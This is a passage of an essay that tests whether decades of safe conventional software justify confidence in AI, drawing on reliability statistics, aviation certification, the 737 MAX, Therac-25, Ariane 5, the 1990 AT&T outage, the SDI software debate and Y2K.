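The rule of three puts a limit on the failure rate, but a passenger or regulator might prefer to know how long the clean run is likely to continue. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked this out for an observer who knows almost nothing about the program and treats every failure rate as equally plausible.

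If the rate is λ failures an hour, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). After t₀ clean hours, the observer gives each possible rate a weight of e^(−λt₀), since high rates make such a clean run unlikely. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over all the rates, with those weights, gives

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, then, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, of another 9,000 is 10%, and of another million is about 0.1%. The observer would have to see a billion clean hours before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

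Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer with some faith in how the developers worked. In their example, this observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program is as likely as not to last a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so almost all the confidence comes from what the observer already believed.

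The same reasoning applies to the argument from precedent. Someone who knew only that software had run for fifty years without a catastrophe should give about even odds of another fifty years without one. Most people are far more confident than that about payroll systems, and rightly, because they know what a payroll system does and how little it can affect. Their extra confidence comes from that knowledge rather than from the record, so they can't transfer it to an AI system they understand much less well.

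A good record for a *method* does not help much either. If a method has succeeded in all ten attempts, an observer who started out knowing nothing about it should still expect one chance in 12 that the next program will fall short. Even that calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building software to land an aircraft automatically is like building software to control it in flight, and answered that nobody had a convincing way to measure similarity between programs. The similarity between an autopilot and a language model is much more doubtful.

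Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the results could be trusted. They also objected to readers who used their argument to defend DO-178B as it stood. They thought that if nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate, engineers should say so and let society decide whether to accept the risk.

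### The evidence that fills the gap

DO-178C relies instead on evidence that the software is correct, and requires more evidence for more dangerous functions. But the targets are failure rates, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by any particular amount. From level B to level A, the target failure rate falls by a factor of 100, while the number of objectives, by Rushby's count, rises by one.

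The best answer is that a program with no dangerous fault will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. In *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini combine confidence that a program has no faults with experience of using it. Let q be the probability that the program is free of faults, and p its chance of failure per use if it is not. The chance of surviving n uses is then

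q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but q does not change. An engineer who is 99% confident that the program has no dangerous fault can therefore be at least 99% confident that it will never fail dangerously, whether it flies ten times or a billion. Experience helps with the remaining 1%, because a serious fault will probably show up early.

It is hard to say whether the 99% is justified. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, was still proposing experiments to test the theory. In his earlier review he had doubted that DO-178B alone gave anything like the assurance its targets implied. Software had played a part in several incidents, including one near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, when an Airbus A330 briefly went out of control, seriously injuring people. From such cases he guessed that recent software failed about once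 in 10 million hours, or more often, at least 100 times the target rate for level A.

Rushby attributes much of the good record to conditions surrounding the rules. Investigators study every accident and publish what they learn. Airliners are fundamentally alike, and big changes come 10 or 20 years apart. Few companies build the systems, most of them have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus used to watch their suppliers closely. Rushby worried that outsourcing was already weakening some of these protections. In *Explaining Software Certification*, he says people should find out why certification works before extending it to fields such as cars.

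This supports the cause premise only in a modified form. Specification, testing and review probably helped make aircraft software safe, but they did so in a slow, experienced industry that investigated its mistakes in public. An AI company could adopt the paperwork of DO-178C in a year or two, but it could not build up that experience and record of public investigation so quickly. It would also have to stop releasing a substantially new system every few months.

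Engineers can also design a system to depend less on its software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that forbid engineers to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it is built. If a plant needs better protection than that, its designers must add separate safety mechanisms. MacKenzie found that the same caution was behind the low number of deaths from computers.

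### The 737 MAX and the missing requirement

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

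MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor falsely indicated that the nose was much too high. The software pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and the software pushed it down again.

The software largely met its specification. Boeing's engineers had allowed it to act on a single sensor, and had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and stop it within seconds. MC/DC could have shown that every condition in the code worked, but not that the code was missing a condition requiring the second sensor to agree. Rushby had already identified this weakness, and found that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

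He therefore distinguishes correct software, which does what its requirements state, from perfect software, which does what they *should* have stated. MCAS arguably leaves the record of aircraft software clean if the standard is correctness, but not if it is perfection. The long service of earlier 737s was not evidence about MCAS, since they did not have it.

People were also slow to correct the fault. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots about the danger but let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash came more than four months later, and regulators grounded the fleet only after that. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rose too high.

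### The A320 recall

The recall of Airbus A320s in November 2025 went much better. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched downwards without any command from the pilots. It landed safely in Florida, but some people on board were hurt. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. On 28 November it called for immediate changes to about 6,000 aircraft, and European regulators ordered airlines to make them before the aircraft carried passengers again.

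For most of the fleet, the repair meant reverting to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Airbus said on 1 December that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work. Diagnosing the problem after one incident had taken four weeks, and correcting nearly all of the fleet then took a weekend.

The precedent is most reassuring here because engineers could identify the affected version, they had an older one that worked, and somebody had the authority to ground aircraft until airlines installed it. All three would be worth having for AI, and none requires a program that people can read line by line. But this was a passive fault, like the one in CrowdStrike's file.

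### Trained models under the same rules

Aviation also offers a direct test of the likeness premise, because engineers have tried to apply DO-178C to trained models. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) considered a neural network trained in advance and then frozen, so that it learns nothing in flight. They found that such a network cannot meet several of the DO-178C objectives as written.

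The links from requirements to code are the clearest example. A programmer can point to the line that raises the braking panels, but a network's weights are not derived from the requirements, and nobody can point to the ones that make it recognise a runway sign. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) still treats this as a point where DO-178C fails for AI. Its objection that a network may give different outputs for the same input is weaker, because a frozen network normally repeats the same arithmetic.

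In the approach Dmitriev and colleagues propose, the trained network serves as the detailed requirements for the code. Nobody can read those requirements, so reviewers can't check them for accuracy and consistency, and testers can't show that their tests cover them. Developers could try to treat the weights as a file of settings, but DO-178C would then require them to verify all the behaviour those settings produce, which is hopeless for a large network.

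Code coverage has the opposite defect, because a network passes too easily. Its code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run in the same way for every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single randomly chosen input exercised 100% of the code. Full coverage in the braking-panel example meant that testers had examined every condition in the decision, but they would learn almost nothing from full coverage of a network, because its decisions are encoded in the weights rather than the code.

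These problems do not prevent approval at level D, because the objectives for detailed requirements apply only at higher levels. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network could meet every level D objective. So DO-178C as written can allow trained models, but most easily where their failure would do little harm.

Regulators and industry are working on rules for more demanding uses. A joint group from two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been developing a standard for trained models since 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on the objectives it expects to set, and the FAA has published research on a neural network that helps guide an aircraft to land. When Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed these documents in *Runway Sign Classifier*, none was a final standard, and they thought one might take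 several more years. That is not unusually slow for aviation, where DO-178C took nearly seven years even though it mostly added to an existing document.

In the meantime, a developer can propose another way to satisfy the intent of an objective, but Rushby notes that DO-178B seldom states that intent. A very large set of test images might replace MC/DC if its only purpose is thorough testing. But MC/DC may also be meant to expose functions that nobody asked for, and it is unclear whether any number of images could do that.

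*Runway Sign Classifier* describes a cautiously designed system that reads airport signs from a camera. It can warn the pilots or apply the brakes if the aircraft is about to pass a sign without permission, which is a level C function. Two networks with different designs process each image. Different people built them, in different programming languages, and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators. A conventional program compares the outputs and withholds the result if the networks read the sign differently or locate it in clearly different places.

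The designers also wrote down the conditions that the pictures had to cover, including three airports, four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres. The National Academies call for something similar for all dependable software, because no system is dependable under all conditions and a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit. A system can still fail outside its stated conditions, but an operator can tell when it has left them.

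The weak point is that both networks may fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson found with ordinary programs. Both may misread a sign half covered by snow, and if they make the same mistake, comparing their outputs will not reveal it. Dmitriev and colleagues left fully autonomous taxiing, which would need level A or B, for future work.

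## Therac-25 and Ariane 5, where trusted code was moved

The designers of the runway sign reader wrote down the airports, weather and distances it was meant for. Engineers who skip this step can move a program that has always worked into conditions where it fails. This happened with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996. Both times, past success helped persuade people that the code needed no further checking. The accidents test the scope premise, that people will use AI in conditions the record of ordinary software covers.

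### A machine without its interlocks

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the most detailed account of the Therac-25. It draws on lawsuits and government files because no official investigation took place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French partner. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which stop the beam from coming on when something is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL adapted the Therac-6 software and borrowed routines from the Therac-20, but it left out many of the hardware interlocks and relied on software checks instead.

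The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deeper tissue, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target to produce X-rays. The X-rays then passed through a filter that absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The great danger was that the stronger beam would fire while the turntable was in the wrong position.

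This happened at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the fault from AECL's description, which left some questions open.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, the more common treatment, when she meant "e" for electrons, and moved to the bottom of the screen.
2. The program looked up the settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
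3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom, all within the eight seconds.
4. The program was supposed to look for changes while it adjusted the magnets. But it cleared a marker too early, after its first pass through a delay routine, and without the marker it ignored any later change.
5. Another part of the program did read the new entry, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. No part of the program checked that the turntable and the beam settings matched.
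6. The screen showed the corrected entry and the message "beam ready", so she turned on the beam.

The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The radiation overwhelmed the measuring instruments, so the screen showed a dose that was too low, with the unexplained message "Malfunction 54". The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed and gave him a second dose. He died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same sequence of keystrokes led to a fatal overdose for another patient at the same center.

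The center had used the machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the first of these accidents. The operator had become faster with practice, and only a fast typist could make the correction within eight seconds. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could reproduce the fault at will. So the 500 safe treatments were probably evidence only that the machine was safe with slower typing. The operator's greater speed had changed the operating conditions, and nobody would think to report such a change.

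### Blown fuses in Chicago

The Therac-20 contained the same fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine. This might happen three times a week and then not for months. After the Tyler accidents he experimented and found that certain ways of editing the entries set off the fault. On the Therac-20 this was only a nuisance, because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

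The Therac-20's safety record therefore depended on both the code and the interlocks. When AECL reused the code without the interlocks, it left out the part that had been preventing injuries. Leveson and Turner conclude that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. They call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because it has already been used heavily.

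The blown fuses were also a visible warning. Each one marked a software failure that a backup had caught, but a count of injuries would not have included any of them.

### The manufacturer's numbers and denials

In March 1983, AECL estimated the Therac-25's risks with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes and gives each a probability. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the chance that it would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, but justified neither figure. AECL also left programming errors out of the analysis, on the grounds that tests and use in the field had reduced them.

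Later, AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if there had been no failures in that time, the rule of three would only have put the failure rate below about one per 900 hours.

AECL met the first complaints with the same confidence. After a patient in Marietta, Georgia, suffered severe burns in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers told him it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

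A patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December. AECL replied that no malfunction could have caused them and that apparently no other patients had had similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later cited the claimed factor of 100,000 as a reason the staff had not suspected the machine. After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers again said an overdose was impossible. The center put the machine back into use on 7 April 1986, and the second overdose followed on 11 April.

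AECL's reasoning was circular. It dismissed each injury partly because there had been no others, then didn't count that injury when it judged the next one. The Post Office protected Horizon's reputation in much the same way. American reporting rules made it easier for AECL to dismiss injuries, because manufacturers had to report them but hospitals did not. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

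After Tyler, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch beneath it. In January 1987 a different fault injured another patient in Yakima, who received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. During setup, the program added one to a counter on every pass through a routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments.

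AECL then commissioned a new safety analysis, which assumed that software would fail once in 10,000 hours and justified that rate by the Therac-25's own past performance (Leveson and Turner 1993, section "Safety Analysis of the Therac-25"). Leveson and Turner object that using one rate for every kind of software error is like using one rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. More usefully, AECL added hardware interlocks, which can stop an overdose whatever the software does.

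### A number too large for Ariane 5

The Therac-25 is easy to dismiss because AECL was careless, but the engineers behind Ariane 5 were much more careful. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) praises their engineering and documentation, and the code that failed had an excellent record.

Engineers took Ariane 5's guidance unit, which measures the rocket's position and movement, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of its software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it. The Inquiry Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane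 4.

During those 40 seconds the software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's sideways speed. It then converted the number from a 64-bit format, which can hold very large values, to a 16-bit integer. Sixteen bits have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns. Half represent negative numbers and one represents zero, so the largest value is 32,767.

Suppose, for illustration, that the horizontal bias never rose above 10,000 on an Ariane 4 flight, less than a third of its limit of 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. If the bias grew in proportion, it would have reached 50,000 over the same period and passed the limit about two thirds of the way through. The actual failure came about 30 seconds after lift-off. Under the same assumption, any bias that had exceeded a fifth of the limit on Ariane 4 would have overflowed on Ariane 5, and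 no number of Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the problem.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that each was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the requirements for the guidance unit, so nobody tested the unit with the new flight path. In 1992 they also decided to leave the real units out of simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered them already qualified. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure on the ground by running the software with the actual trajectory.

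Ariane 5 carried a second guidance unit in case the first one broke. The two units had identical hardware and software and were on the same flight, so they calculated the same oversized number. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed about a twentieth of a second later. An identical spare guards against random breakdowns but not, as MacKenzie had warned, against a design error in both copies.

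The error did more harm because the specification required a unit to shut down after any software error. That rule was meant for broken hardware, which a working backup could replace, but here it shut down two units whose hardware was working. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air broke the rocket apart.

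The Inquiry Board also criticized the assumption behind these decisions, that software is correct until someone finds a fault in it. It recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. The weak conclusion of the argument from precedent is about who has to produce evidence. Under the Board's recommendation, the person who wants to rely on the old record has to produce the evidence.

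### When a record may count

Safety engineers call a component "proven in use" when they claim that its long service makes it trustworthy. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes a typical example. A company wanted to put its software into new American nuclear power reactors because the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. This was a small version of the argument from precedent. The nuclear regulator had the claim studied, and Loebl's task was to find grounds for approving or rejecting it.

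Engineers who want to call reused software proven in use must meet conditions set by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment. The conditions appear in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a supplement to its general safety standard, IEC 61508. Engineers must describe the software and its previous use, and document every combination of inputs, order of operations and timing that will occur in the new use. They must show that these combinations occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency, and that the hardware and the pattern of demands are identical. They must also analyse the operating experience and test the software together with the hardware.

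The reused code in both accidents would have failed these conditions. The Therac-25 had different hardware from the Therac-20, and Ariane 5 produced inputs that Ariane 4 never had. Checking the timing condition might also have drawn attention to an edit completed in under eight seconds.

Even a perfect record has limited uses under IEC 61508. The standard has four safety levels, and the supplement allows proven-in-use claims only at the lower two. According to a guide to the standard from Omron, a maker of industrial controls, such a claim also cannot replace the requirements for how a system behaves after it detects a fault. Ariane 5's guidance units detected their fault correctly but responded to it wrongly.

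The rule's purpose implies three more conditions. The software must be unchanged, since service with one version doesn't count as service with another. People must notice and report failures, or a clean record may only mean that nobody was looking. And there must be enough service to support the claim, which can be checked with the rule of three.

### From ordinary software to AI

The argument from precedent fails the condition that the item be unchanged almost by definition, since a language model is not a later version of a payroll system. Some parts of an AI product, such as the operating system and the code that multiplies numbers, do have long records. Those records are good evidence that the computer will carry out the model's arithmetic correctly, but not that the result will be good advice.

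Comparable conditions are almost as hard to establish. A general chat assistant accepts any text. Even 20-word messages drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words have 10⁸⁰ possible forms, most of them nonsense but far too many of them meaningful to list. Ordinary programs can also have too many inputs to list, so IEC suggests dividing the inputs into groups. On Ariane 5 the important division was simply whether a number fitted into 16 bits, and an engineer could find that limit by reading the code. A trained model's code contains no such boundary. Two requests that look alike to a person may produce very different behaviour, so testers cannot be sure that a good answer to one is evidence about the other.

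A longer service record does not help while these two conditions fail. Fifty years of payroll software provides a great deal of evidence, but mainly about payroll software. Fault reporting is mixed even for ordinary software, since people ignored faults in Horizon and the Therac-25 for years. It may well be worse for AI, because radiation burns are hard to miss, while someone who acts on subtly bad advice may never connect the result with the model.

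A defender could fairly object that these conditions are too strict, since hardly any phone update would meet them, yet people sensibly install updates. A system can be safe without qualifying as proven in use, and a record that falls short of the standard can still be some evidence. But weak evidence is enough for a phone update because a bad one usually does limited harm and the maker can replace it. Applying the same standard of evidence to a possible catastrophe would require first showing that the harm is limited, which is the point in dispute.

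### From one model to the next

An AI model's safety record is a more promising guide to the safety of its successor, because the two may have the same users, purpose and developer. This is also the inference that developers are most likely to rely on.

It still fails the condition that the item be unchanged. AECL reused particular routines, which an engineer could compare line by line. A developer who trains a new model may keep no part of the old one, and even an update to an existing model can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

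The other conditions are easier to meet. A developer can give the new model requests that people sent to the old one and compare the answers, much as a ground test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5. Experience in service also builds up faster than it ever has for an aircraft. If people hold 100 million conversations with a model in one day and none leads to some immediate and obvious harm, the rule of three puts the rate of that harm below about three in 100 million. A developer that keeps logs can also investigate a complaint better than AECL could, because the Therac-25 kept no detailed record of what its software had done.

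These advantages are real, but they apply mainly to harms that appear within one conversation and that somebody recognizes. The calculation also treats the conversations as independent, although one hidden fault could affect millions of them at once, as the fault in CrowdStrike's update affected millions of computers.

Developers build a new model to do what the old one could not. Ariane 5's faster acceleration was part of what made it a new rocket, and it also took the reused code outside the conditions in which it had proved reliable. People will give a more capable model longer tasks and more access to other systems, so requests copied from its predecessor will soon stop representing how it is used. A good record can speed up this change. If an older model made few serious mistakes while a person approved each of its actions, a company may decide that the approvals are unnecessary. That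 would repeat AECL's mistake with the interlocks, because the record reflected the person's checks as well as the model's behavior. The company could guard against this by counting how often the person had to step in, the equivalent of counting blown fuses.

### The rules that followed

A defender of the precedent can reply that engineers learn from accidents like these. Leveson and Turner report that after the Therac-25, the FDA improved its reporting system and extended its guidelines to software. In 1990, a change in American law required hospitals to report incidents too. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board made 14 recommendations, including that engineers put trajectory data in their specifications, list the hidden assumptions in their code, and run no software in flight unless the flight needs it. Under the IEC's conditions, an engineer could not now treat either program as proven in use. The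 harm was also limited to six patients and a rocket, so on this view the accidents are examples of the process that made software safe.

There is much truth in this, but the lessons spread slowly. Interlocks were already standard when AECL left them out. In September 1985 an independent consultant recommended a separate check on the turntable, and Canadian officials asked for one that November, but AECL did not agree to add it until after the last of the six overdoses. Leveson and Turner published their warning about reused software in July 1993, three years before Ariane 5 flew. In 2013, Ladkin reported in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* that a German committee was still working on how to assess whether software was proven in use.

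The reply also depends on people surviving the first accident. Other hospitals can learn from a tragedy like six overdoses, but a catastrophe might leave nobody able to write the new rule, or might do most of its damage before anyone could.

The rules exist to stop people from assuming that a good record will carry over to a new system. Anyone who relies on them therefore can't make that assumption about AI, as the strong conclusion does. The weak conclusion holds up better, because the rules give AI developers definite steps to follow: state the intended conditions, test the new system under them, and keep the independent safeguards until there is evidence from the new use. A developer can do this fairly well for a model that reads runway signs. For a general assistant, even the first step is hard, because the developer would have to write down in advance everything people will ask of it.

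## Missile defence and Y2K, two earlier disputes about software fears

Fears about software twice became a matter of national policy in the late twentieth century. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued over whether anyone could trust the software for an American shield against nuclear missiles. In the 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the way computers stored dates, a problem known as Y2K. Neither dispute ended in disaster, and many people now remember Y2K as a false alarm.

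### Parnas's case against the missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software that could detect an attack, calculate the path of each missile, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether they had hit. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the panel that advised the government about this software, resigned. In the essays he wrote to accompany his resignation, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. He did not object to weapons in general. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle computer program for a fighter-bomber and still advised the Navy.

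Parnas began by explaining why software surprises engineers more than bridges do. A bridge that bends slightly under a 10-tonne lorry will bend slightly more under an 11-tonne one, so a few tests tell an engineer a lot about the loads in between. In a program, a tiny change in the input can send the computer down a different path, and there are too many paths to test them all. Parnas thought programmers coped by trial and error, writing a program without expecting it to be right, correcting the mistakes that testers found, and releasing it once new mistakes turned up slowly enough to satisfy their managers. He thought users learned to expect the mistakes that remained.

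SDI would have ruled out most of this trial and error. Programmers who write software to aim weapons have to make assumptions about the targets, for example when they decide which radar signals to filter out as noise. An enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle. It could also attack the shield, so nobody could predict which computers and sensors would still be working.

No one could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test missile defence software. Parnas wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even minor changes to the software in military aircraft required ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still appeared in battle.

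The military usually corrected such faults in the field. It flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A nuclear war might be over in an hour or so, which would leave no time for repairs and little time for someone to doubt the computer, as Stanislav Petrov did during the false alarm of 1983.

*Computing for SDI*, a draft reply from July 1985, objected that no law of computer science makes even the most complex programs impossible to verify. Parnas's essays already contained an answer. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons, so a proof would mean little even if somebody produced one.

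Parnas did not expect AI to help much. He had seen some outstanding AI work, but no general technique that would solve the problem. He thought it was dangerous to build programs from rules of thumb, with developers adding a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones did not handle. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. People wrote those rules by hand, so his complaint does not apply directly to trained models. But training also works by correcting errors on examples until the results look good, which leaves much the same doubt about how the model will handle a new case.

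### The telephone network as a precedent

An obvious reply to Parnas was that engineers had already built an enormous system that depended on software, the American telephone network, and it worked very well. Kuhn (1997) later studied the network's failures and found that software errors caused only 2% of downtime. Overloads caused 44%, acts of nature 18% and mistakes by telephone company staff 14%.

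The reply is a version of the argument from precedent, and its weak point is the scope premise. Parnas had seen software keep working despite failures of its parts only under four conditions. The telephone network met most of these conditions, but he thought SDI met none.

| Parnas's condition | Telephone network | Missile shield |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures show what is likely to go wrong | Engineers had years of daily traffic to learn from | Nobody had ever fought such a battle |
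| Parts rarely fail, and fail independently | Usually true, but many switches ran the same software | An attacker would try to disable many parts at once |
| The system has capacity to spare | Engineers could plan for ordinary demand | Nobody could predict the largest attack |
| A missed deadline does no lasting harm | The caller can dial again | A warhead gets through |

Telephone companies could also repair their software and try again the next day. Kuhn concluded that human intervention was one key to the network's reliability, but Parnas expected almost none during a nuclear war. The network's record was therefore good evidence that engineers could run a vast system under forgiving conditions, but weak evidence about SDI.

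### The AT&T failure of 15 January 1990

The second row is the weak point in the telephone column. On a Monday afternoon in January 1990, switches, the large computers that routed calls, failed together across the long-distance network of the American company AT&T. They were all running the same software. Kemp (1990) posted the company's account in *AT&T Crash Statement*.

1. A switch in New York developed a minor hardware fault. It stopped accepting calls for a few seconds while it recovered, and the switches connected to it marked it as out of service.
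2. When it resumed, it began sending them calls again. In each connected switch, a processor responded to the first call by updating its record of which switches were working.
3. For several seconds after this, the processor was vulnerable. If two more calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data, and it had to restart.
4. A duplicate processor took over, but another closely spaced pair of calls disabled that one too. The whole switch was then cut off.
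5. As each switch recovered, it sent out its own backlog of calls and set off the same failure in others.

The cause was a single faulty line in software that AT&T had installed in all 114 switches in December. The software, written in C, chose how to handle each type of message with a "switch" statement, a programming construct unrelated to telephone switches. *All Circuits are Busy Now* traces the fault to a "break" instruction in an "if" clause within that statement. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash* explains that the programmer thought the instruction applied to the "if" clause. In C it ends the whole "switch" statement, so the program skipped steps it needed to perform.

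*How one line of code caused a $60 million loss*, from Engineer's Codex, prints pseudocode in which the program reached this line only if a call came from a switch marked as out of service while a certain storage area was not empty. That combination would be rare in ordinary use, which helps explain why the timing of the calls mattered so much. Calls slightly further apart did no harm, which is the kind of abrupt change that Parnas had described.

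AT&T said that it had tested the software rigorously but could not have predicted this combination of events. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash* disputes this, arguing that the tests had clearly never exercised the faulty branch. The objection seems fair. The rules for critical flight software would have required testers to exercise that branch, though to catch the fault they would also have had to notice that the result was wrong.

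*Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reported AT&T's estimate that about half the calls on its network did not go through. *All Circuits are Busy Now* puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million over nine hours, but BTW Media notes that later accounts differ and there is no single audited total.

Until that afternoon, the 114 switches had run the software for about a month, some 80,000 hours between them, without a failure. If switches failed independently, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below one in about 27,000 hours, and even a single failure during those nine hours would have been surprising. But the failure spread through the network. As with CrowdStrike's update, running many copies of one program was not equivalent to running many separate tests.

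### What the failure settles

AT&T's engineers tried their standard remedies, but none worked. They did not yet understand the fault, so they studied the messages passing between switches and reduced the load by suspending traffic on the backup signalling links. The network was stable by 11:30 that night. AT&T had made the December update partly to let switches reach those backup links more quickly. The next day the engineers went back to the previous version of the software, then found the faulty code and reproduced the failure in a laboratory.

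This gives some support to both sides of the SDI dispute. Parnas was right that one small mistake could disable a very large and carefully tested system. But the telephone network's defenders can fairly say that one outage did not make it unreliable, since it was working again the same day and, according to Kuhn's figures, software was not a major cause of its downtime.

The recovery also shows why the network was a poor precedent for SDI. The engineers had nine hours, a previous version that worked, and a fault that stayed the same while they studied it. Nobody was changing the pattern of calls to defeat them. Nine hours is several times as long as the war Parnas had in mind, so a missile shield repair that took as long would have come too late.

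The telephone industry did not remove the danger at once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, failures spread through Pacific Bell's and Bell Atlantic's networks in June 1991, and federal regulators then planned to ask telephone companies to guard against failures spreading this way.

None of this proves Parnas right about SDI, because the United States never built the shield that Reagan had described. For the same reason, the absence of a disastrous software failure in a nuclear war is no evidence that Parnas's fear was exaggerated. That would be true even if everyone had agreed with him and cancelled the project for that reason.

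### The two-digit year

The Y2K fault was much simpler than anything in SDI. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 1965 became 65. In 1999, a program could find the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99 to get 34. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65.

According to the Senate committee report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the fault arose because computer memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s and programmers expected companies to replace the software long before 2000. A contributor to a Columbia Engineering oral history recalled that the early computers copied the format of older records, and that later programmers could have afforded two more characters for the year but were not planning that far ahead.

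As 2000 approached, people feared power cuts, failing water supplies, lost bank records and aircraft that stopped working in flight, according to Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Much of the alarm concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, vehicles and industrial equipment. These chips were hard to inspect, and owners often had to replace the equipment to fix them.

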